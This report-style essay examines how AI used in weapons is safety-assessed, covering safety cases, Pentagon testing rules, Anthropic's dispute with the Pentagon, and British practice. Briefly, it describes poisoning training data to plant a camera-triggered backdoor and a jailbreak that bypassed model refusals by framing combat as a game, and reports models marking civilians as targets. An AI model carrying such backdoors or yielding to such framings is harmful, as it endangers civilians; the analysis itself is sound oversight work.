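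It is also unclear which public should decide. People who live near an American reactor can vote for the politicians who oversee its regulator, but people near a battlefield usually cannot vote in the country sending the munitions. Khlaaf and Myers West recognise the problem when they ask who should be kept safe, but leave it to future governing bodies.

They are less convincing when they link a preference for societal risk limits to autocracy, because by their own account democracies use both individual and societal limits. Also, of the two, only a societal limit would catch a fault that made 1,000 munitions fail on the same night.

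### What "safety case" and "red-teaming" mean

Weapons engineers use "safety" to mean preventing unintended harm. AI developers often use it to mean alignment, which is how well a model follows human intentions, or to mean keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. A munition perfectly aligned with its commander's intention to destroy tanks could still misidentify a bus as a tank.

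Engineers normally start with a risk limit and then use a safety case to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have reversed this order. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to a "robustness target set based on a safety case", so the target depends partly on the safety case instead of being fixed beforehand. Other companies' safety cases are meant to show that a model will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. An engineer could not test such a claim without knowing what counts as a catastrophe and how unlikely it has to be.

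"Red-teaming" has changed its meaning more than once. Red teams originally played the enemy in American war games. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether the defenders notice and respond. At AI companies, red-teamers mostly try to get a model to produce harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West think stress-testing would be more useful, because it tests a system at the limits of the conditions it is supposed to handle. Testers might fly the loitering munition at maximum range in the thickest fog in which the army planned to use it.

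They worry that an official will see "safety case" in a company's documents and assume that the company has done what a weapons programme would do. That is plausible, although a competent reviewer would read the evidence as well as the title. They give no example of an official who approved a weapon because of this assumption.

### Replies from those who write safety cases for AI

Researchers who write safety cases for AI had already answered some of these criticisms. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues ask developers to first specify the outcomes they must prevent, and recommend setting an acceptable probability for each. A developer can then argue that its AI cannot cause those outcomes, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well despite being able to cause them. As a last option, the developer can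 rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Engineers use safety cases in a similar way, but no regulator has yet set the acceptable probabilities for AI.

The UK AI Security Institute also defines a safety case in a fairly traditional way. In 2024 Geoffrey Irving, one of its senior researchers, described it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. But the institute planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on humans losing control of them, which is a different problem from a munition mistaking a bus for a tank.

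*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York, comes closest to what Khlaaf and Myers West want. It treats a foundation model as one part of a larger system that people use in a particular setting, and it builds on AMLAS, the York method for assessing learned components. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that this approach makes general safety arguments easier to check, but they object that the paper contains no concrete risk thresholds and lets "AI advisors" judge which risks are acceptable.

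The first objection is odd, because Khlaaf and Myers West themselves insist that a safety case should not set its own threshold. The threshold has to come from elsewhere, and the York researchers cannot supply a limit that no government has set. The objection to AI advisors is more serious, because if an army let one AI system decide whether the risk from another was acceptable, no official would have to answer for the decision.

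So the claim that AI researchers have made the term "safety case" meaningless is too sweeping. Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger argument about the companies' own frameworks, which seldom state how likely a failure may be and mostly cover catastrophic misuse or loss of control. An army would learn almost nothing about putting a model in a munition from a sound safety case for releasing it as a chatbot.

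### General tests and particular weapons

Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, and they have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that judging a model's fitness for choosing targets by its scores on puzzles makes as little sense as certifying an aircraft with such a test.

Tests published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 support them. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* reports how accurately models could work out where photographs had been taken. The best model's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for top players of an online geography game on a similar but not identical task. The model placed only 24% of the photographs within a kilometre of the right place, so intelligence analysts could use it to narrow a search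 but not to aim a shell.

The researchers also had models write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. A box around the vehicle in the first camera frame marked the target for the software, so the test did not measure how well models choose targets. The table shows how often the drone hit the vehicle when it ran software written by Claude Opus 5, the most successful model.

| Simulated vehicle | Launches that hit |
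|---|---|
| Parked and brightly coloured | 80% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% |
| Moving at varying speed past roadside clutter | 30% |
| Painted in a drab colour | 8% |
| Camouflaged, evading or among decoys | close to zero |

A buyer who saw only the first row would badly misjudge how the drone would perform in a war. The simulation also left out the hardware problems of a real drone, and Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces physical tests. The company ran the simulated tests to study how people might misuse its models, not to certify a weapon.

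General tests are more useful for ruling a model out than for approving it. If a model cannot do a job even in easy conditions, reviewers can reject it without arranging expensive trials. A good result shows only that the model is worth testing more specifically.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the Pentagon of relying on such tests too. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. They report that the task force tested general capabilities, and that the rapid experimentation unit that replaced it published few details of its test methods. But the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and recommended against using them in operations.

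Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose work Khlaaf and Myers West cite, showed that an attacker could have corrupted a small part of two large collections of training images for about $60 by buying expired web addresses that the collections drew images from. Commercial and military versions of a foundation model can share training data, so an enemy might tamper with a model years before anyone thought of using it in a weapon. Ordinary trials would probably miss the tampering if it took effect only when a pattern the enemy had chosen appeared on camera.

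### Have armies fielded weapons that older rules would have stopped?

Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that developers have been able to deploy systems that perform far below the thresholds standard safety processes would enforce in other fields. Checking this for a weapon would require its rate of dangerous failures and a limit that applied to it, and they do not give both for any weapon. Their table of thresholds lists Safety Integrity Levels, which come from civil industry.

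Those levels are easy to misapply. Lavender, the Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants, was reportedly wrong about 10% of the time, but that rate is not comparable to SIL 1, which allows a protective function to fail on up to 10% of demands. A relief valve that fails one time in ten still prevents nine accidents out of ten, whereas each wrong name on a target list creates a new danger.

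Some of their examples do suggest careless testing. They describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. In a 2026 interview, Khlaaf described how a language model that translated intercepted Arabic confused a word for "payment" with one for a weapon's payload, which she said put people on a target list. Reviewers could have looked for both kinds of error in advance. But both programs advised people rather than selecting and attacking targets themselves, and neither example includes a failure rate.

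*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) similarly warns that civilian research may end up in weapons without rigorous validation. It gives examples of AI-enabled weapons already used in combat, including Russia's Lancet loitering munition. This is also a reason to ask for test results, but it does not show that a weapon has failed to meet a limit.

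Conventional weapons had no numerical limit on wrong-target strikes, so AI developers cannot have lowered one. They may, however, have weakened the practice of requiring evidence about a system's particular use before it enters service. That would matter a great deal, because without a limit, safety depends even more on the quality of the review.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, an AI company restricted a military use of its models, telling the Pentagon that they were not good enough for it, and the Pentagon objected to the restriction. This was nearly the opposite of what Khlaaf and Myers West had described.

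The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

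Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to accept the clause. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February, that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that they would need proper guardrails, which did not yet exist. He also said that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

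The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage and similar threats, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

#### The Pentagon's answer

Hegseth does not seem to have argued that Claude was reliable enough. At a meeting two days before Amodei's statement, he praised its "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

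Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later said the company had expected officials to call it for permission whenever they needed an exception to its rules.

An armed force has good reason to worry that a weapon's manufacturer may forbid a mission, because commanders cannot then rely on the weapon in their plans. But this worry is about who controls the weapon, and it would be just as serious if Claude never made a mistake. An "any lawful use" clause does not address reliability either, because the law may allow an army to use a weapon that its own safety engineers would advise against.

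#### The court rulings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled against the government on one of the two designations, finding that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that Anthropic could not access a model to change it or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

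On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its motives were irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

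Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

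Neither court had to decide how often Claude would attack the wrong target. Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors, so even if the company won completely, the Pentagon would not have to adopt its view of what its models can do.

The appeals court and Amodei also meant different things by reliability. Formosa Deportiva reported that the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract could make it unreliable for military operations, meaning it might not do what commanders asked. Amodei meant that it would make dangerous mistakes. Making a weapon more reliable in one sense can make it less reliable in the other, just as extra locks on a fuze can cause duds.

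### The evidence on reliability

Anthropic gave no error rate in its February statement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's view came from training and testing its models, and from knowing their "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer's judgement of its own product deserves some weight, especially when stating it puts an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's judgement, and the company also had something to gain because its reputation rests on caution.

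The Pentagon and outside firms test each new Claude model before military use. They give it tasks that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. These tests are more specific than a general exam and closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West recommend. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have published results for a foundation model that selects targets in an actual weapon.

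The closest public evidence comes from Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 it reported the results of asking models from eight companies to find military targets in simulated drone images and real satellite photographs. The models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

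Many of the models also marked the school in Minab that American missiles had hit in February. The photographs were taken in 2024 and 2025, years after a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military compound. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model.

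That figure is not a weapon's error rate. Vals was testing whether the models would help with targeting at all, and sometimes asked for three targets, which may have encouraged the models to mark doubtful ones. Repeated trials with pictures of one school also reveal little about how a model would treat other buildings. An army could give the model clearer images, stricter instructions and a list of protected sites.

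Even so, 69% is bad enough to show a problem without a precise failure rate. Red-teaming, like simulation, provides better evidence when it finds failures than when it finds none. Vals also found that it could often overcome a model's refusal by presenting the battlefield as a game, so a designer relying on such refusals as a safeguard would know they were weak.

#### Software that only advises

Khlaaf thinks the argument over Anthropic's "red lines" distracts from the inaccuracy of the technology, which is dangerous even when people approve the targets. The war with Iran is a strong example. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, running inside the Maven system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, although The New York Times had described a more limited role. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare did not prevent this, because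 Maven's users were supposed to make the decisions.

Khlaaf also says that generative AI is often only 50% accurate, but gives no source. The figure does not specify a model or a task, the same fault that she and Myers West find in general tests. A model might translate ordinary conversation almost perfectly and still mistranslate soldiers' slang half the time.

### Have newer models changed anyone's mind?

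AI models have improved considerably since February, but the main participants have not changed their positions. In November, IBTimes UK quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who said, in almost the same words Amodei had used, that the most advanced systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In October, the company had announced rules against using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

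Anthropic does not appear to have published the error rate at which it would consider a model reliable enough. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can judge whether a new model is getting close to it.

The Pentagon's objection is still to the contract terms. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was already preparing to move its classified AI work to other companies' models. Changing supplier solves the contract problem, but the new models might make just as many mistakes.

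Researchers who opposed using generative AI in weapons have not changed their minds either. Cummings still considered it highly unsuitable in 2026. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite a 2025 policy note on the risks of generative AI in weapons by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They stress that neural networks perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, which are common in war. Better models may handle more of these situations, but this has to be shown for the specific weapon and the place where an army plans to use it.

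Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that language models produce their answers from statistical patterns, so their output is probabilistic. This alone does not disqualify them. Fuzes also sometimes fail, and armies accept them because engineers have good grounds for estimating how rarely they do. Nobody has comparable grounds for estimating how often a foundation model that selects targets will fail.

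The appeals court's ruling may make such grounds harder to get. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider it, partly because they feared it would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards. They argue in their brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. A supplier often knows more than its customer about how its product fails. If suppliers become reluctant to raise those failures in negotiations, the Pentagon's own testers will have to find them.

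## Who decides whether an autonomous weapon is safe enough to field?

In the United States, three senior Pentagon officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before full development and again before the armed forces field it, unless the weapon belongs to an exempt class. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, lists what they must verify but sets no maximum error rate. It also relies on an independent test office that the Pentagon has cut heavily since 2025. Britain and the United Nations talks divide the decision differently, but neither appears to have adopted a numerical limit on striking wrong targets.

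### The senior review

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in approving an autonomous weapon both before development and before fielding. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the head of acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, the reviewers check the design and the test plans, including whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, and that somebody will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. Lawyers review the weapon each time. These reviews add to the work of the engineering review boards and the formal acceptance of mishap risk.

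The Department of Defense requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, but sets no maximum for either. A munition that searches five square kilometres for ten minutes could comply, and so could one that searches a province for a day, although the second would have far more chances to attack the wrong vehicle.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This rule is sensible for a weapon that moves from the desert to a city, but harder to apply to a recogniser that developers retrain every month. Senior officials would have to review the same munition again and again if every retraining counted as a substantial change, but if none did, the army could end up using a very different set of weights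 from the one they approved.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Whether a weapon needs the review depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. The table shows how the directive's rules apply to some examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that searches for tanks by itself | Yes | No exemption applies |
| Loitering munition that normally waits for an operator's confirmation but has an autonomous mode | Yes | One of its intended modes is autonomous |
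| Loitering munition that always waits for confirmation | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship against missiles | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends against urgent attacks |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed boat on deployment against drones | No | It protects a deployed uncrewed vehicle |
| Jammer that finds and disables enemy drones by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

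The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the targets are equipment, not people. They are reasonable because a ship under missile attack has only seconds to respond. But the Patriot battery that killed an American pilot in 2003 was a supervised defensive weapon, and a new weapon of that type would probably be exempt. It would still need realistic testing, a legal review and an ordinary safety review.

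A programme manager who wants to field a weapon quickly has a reason to call it semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive limits misuse of the semi-autonomous label by requiring programmes to document why a weapon is exempt and by barring commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. Neither rule helps much if the people who want the weapon write the documentation and nobody else reads it.

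The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that need or specify when a waiver expires. The waiver covers only the review, so testers and lawyers must still do their work. However, three officials who might have challenged the results no longer have to see them.

### What testing has to show

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The standard must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. A munition with a large warhead for use near towns therefore needs stronger evidence than one with a small warhead for use at sea, but officials decide how much stronger. They could accept one wrong target in 100 engagements or insist on no more than one in 10,000, and comply with the directive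 either way.

More than three years later, the minimum thresholds that the directive left to the Pentagon's research officials still do not seem to be public.

Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. If a recogniser started marking ambulances as targets, for example, the army would want a fix in days. But the earlier trials would not establish the corrected software's error rate. The directive requires testers to check that critical safety features still work after a change, which for learned software is much easier than repeating the whole trial.

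### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but no new directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 edition is still the latest public version. The Pentagon could have issued a new one without making it public, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

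The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". It doesn't specify the requirement or the conditions, and an engineer would need both to test a weapon against that definition. The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, which would have been early October. Those methods may be classified, and the order allows for publication only "where appropriate".

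The White House said it made the changes because earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with unnecessary bureaucracy while competitors pressed ahead. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum mentioned constitutional rights and privacy but did little to protect them. That objection has little to do with how often a weapon hits the wrong vehicle.

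CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software and people that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current directive, software that only recommends targets needs no senior review, even if officers approve nearly everything it suggests. The wider definition would require that review, but it would also send many more systems to the three officials who conduct it.

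### The new targeting doctrine

The revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, tells staffs how to choose and attack targets but does not change who may approve a weapon. A new chapter about the future says that the speed of war and enemies' own advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

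The Joint Staff said the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and war games. A Pentagon official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

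Opponents of autonomous weapons want a firmer rule, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he described as morally repugnant. Some targeting experts suggest that software could compare a target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to check, which might catch an outdated entry like the one for the Minab school. This kind of automation would advise people and would not need an autonomous weapon.

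### The independent test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether the Pentagon's weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes, evaluates the results and reports to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, it also oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons on its oversight list have met them.

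In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end contractor support within a week. The office then had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how it could be efficient to gut the office that makes sure equipment is safe for the people who use it.

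GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the 92 left for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being cancelled. It is more worrying that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of the Pentagon's about 110 programmes on a streamlined route called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some realistic testing.

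GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a weapon that had. The directive requires realistic testing of an autonomous weapon whichever route the programme takes and whether or not DOT&E oversees it, so the tests should still happen. But there may be no outside expert to question test conditions that are too narrow, such as a trial in which every civilian vehicle is a white van parked in sunshine.

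Announcing a wider overhaul of purchasing in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was accepting a greater risk of buying a flawed weapon to reduce the risk of sending troops into battle without it. When a munition selects its own targets, civilians bear some of the risk that it is flawed.

#### The withdrawn reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. The Pentagon said enemies could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). People now need a military identity card to read the reports, and the Pentagon issues one only after an FBI background check.

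Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had demanded an explanation, and that the law requires the office to publish the annual reports online. The Pentagon's worry is reasonable for current weapons, since an enemy who read that a seeker fails in fog would know when to move tanks, but it is much less convincing for a report from 2003. The reports were also one of the few places where an outsider could have learned that an autonomous weapon had done badly in trials.

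### When the buyer oversees the tests

A month before the reports disappeared, Hegseth created an office to speed up the purchase of drones and other uncrewed systems. Its head, the direct reporting portfolio manager, has authority over most small and medium drones, uncrewed ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons and the software for autonomy and swarming, but not over existing major programmes.

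The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the portfolio manager an unusual combination of jobs. The manager decides whether a programme may proceed, sets its safety certification standards, oversees operational tests, determines when a system is ready for mass production, and can halt the fielding of any system. The same memo, which tells the rest of the Pentagon that "speed of execution is paramount", also requires the policy staff to coordinate with the manager on all policy for uncrewed systems.

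Putting all this in one office makes it clear who is responsible for safety, and lets a manager who sees the same fault in two services' drones stop both. But the manager will be judged largely by how many drones reach the troops and how soon, and a failed test delays delivery. Independent testers exist because people in that position tend to explain away bad results. The memo does not mention who accepts mishap risk, so presumably the acquisition executive still decides on High risks.

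#### The autonomous warfare command

Hegseth announced plans for a larger organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports his view that the war in Ukraine shows armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly, whatever type of drone they use. Preparations are under way as Project Agincourt, and the command should begin work by 1 October 2027.

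The Autonomous Warfare Command's power over testing is not settled. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill includes a similar command with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The article reports that, for now, the portfolio manager is responsible for development testing and a joint task force for autonomous warfare is responsible for operational testing. The project's leaders planned to consult Congress by the end of December about the command's powers. If Congress passes no law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

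A command that tests its own weapons would have precedents, since each American service has its own operational testers, and so does Special Operations Command. As a safeguard, DOT&E usually examines their plans and results, but it can now do this for fewer programmes than before.

The project's leaders said in an October letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. They do not want anyone to declare a system ready "on paper". Combat reveals problems that a test range hides, such as unexpected jamming. But it is poor evidence of how often a weapon hits the wrong target, because a high success rate, like those from Ukraine, does not show what the failed attacks hit. Relying on combat for this evidence would also endanger civilians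 in the area before anyone had estimated the weapon's error rate.

### Delay as a risk

In September 2026 Hegseth issued a memo ordering the Pentagon to approve counter-drone weapons faster. Unauthorised drones were flying over American bases in growing numbers, and he blamed slow safety reviews, among other procedures, for holding up the defences. He reissued the memo with corrections on 5 November. Under the memo, officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

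Several rules in the memo affect safety assessment directly:

- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and finish the paperwork later.
- Lawyers should generally complete a weapon's review within 10 days of getting the information they need.
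- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If the official does not respond within 30 days, the applicant must tell Hegseth's office.

To support the first rule, the task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved precautions, as Vincent (2026) described in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. If the Army has already shown that a gun's mount cannot swing towards its crew, the Air Force would gain little by showing it again. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or troops, according to the Pentagon's official release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

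ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is the right comparison because a base without defences is also in danger.

The incentives favour approval. A reviewer who refuses a gun because its rounds would land in a suburb has to sign an explanation and may be contacted by Hegseth's office. Accounts of the memo describe no similar duty to explain an approval. The reviewer also needs to know whether retraining a drone recogniser is a "material change". If it is not, the Air Force could retrain the software and still rely on the safety review of the old version.

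This matters more because supervised weapons that defend a base against drones are mostly exempt from the senior review, so their main checks before fielding are the ordinary safety and legal reviews that the memo accelerates.

### Reporting incidents

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would supply some of the missing evidence. It would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and set up a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also write the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop it by revising the directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that such weapons work as expected, in a year when the Pentagon had asked to cut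 the office's budget by two-thirds.

A House subcommittee proposed its own programme for reporting AI incidents in May. An incident would include any event in which an AI system caused unintended harm, or could foreseeably have done so. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report incidents, with some protection if they acted in good faith. The law firm Wiley warned in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the definitions were very broad and that companies might become reluctant to share unfinished models with the government. Wiley also considered the protection weak, because it would only prevent contractors from being penalised for the report itself.

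Even a complete list of incidents would not give an error rate without the total number of attacks. The Senate's requirement to keep targeting records could provide that number, so the two measures would be much more useful together. Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would pass Congress. Under the broader House bill, the Pentagon would update its directive but decide more of the details itself.

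### Britain's duty holders

Britain gives more of the responsibility for military safety to the commanders whose people are in danger. This arrangement resulted from an accident in September 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before but had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe.

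British military aviation now has named duty holders, who are personally accountable for risks to life, and the Ministry of Defence has extended the role to other dangerous activities. A duty holder at unit level can stop an activity if its risk is not both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If the unit cannot reduce the risk enough, the decision goes to a more senior commander, then to the head of the service. In the United States, officials who run purchasing programmes make most of these decisions.

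A British duty holder would have to be satisfied that the loitering munition was unlikely to explode in a lorry or fly back towards its crew. It is less clear that the same person would answer for a strike on a foreign bus. Duty holding developed to protect service personnel and bystanders from accidents, while in a war commanders and their lawyers apply the targeting rules that govern whom a weapon may attack. MIL-STD-882E has a similar gap.

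JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, came out in November 2024 and applies to AI throughout British defence. The ministry's main organisations must each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones upwards. JSP 936 does not appear to set an acceptable error rate for target recognition, so the project team has to propose one and justify it.

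British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase could cover an operator who approves every strike or one who only sets the search area. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Without one, Britain cannot send every autonomous weapon to a special review, as the Pentagon does, but nobody can avoid British scrutiny by changing a weapon's label.

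The policy may be changing. The Financial Times reported that Britain might let AI choose targets in war, according to one line in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 2026. This secondhand summary is weak evidence of what ministers intend, and it does not indicate whether a person would still approve each strike.

### Legal review under Article 36

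Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results.

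The protocol forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but it does not give a figure for how inaccurate a weapon must be to fall under the ban. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia faced this question over Orkan artillery rockets, which Croatian Serb forces fired at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away in 1995, killing seven people. At that range the rockets could miss by roughly a kilometre, and each one scattered bomblets. The judges found that the rockets could not hit specific targets from that distance.

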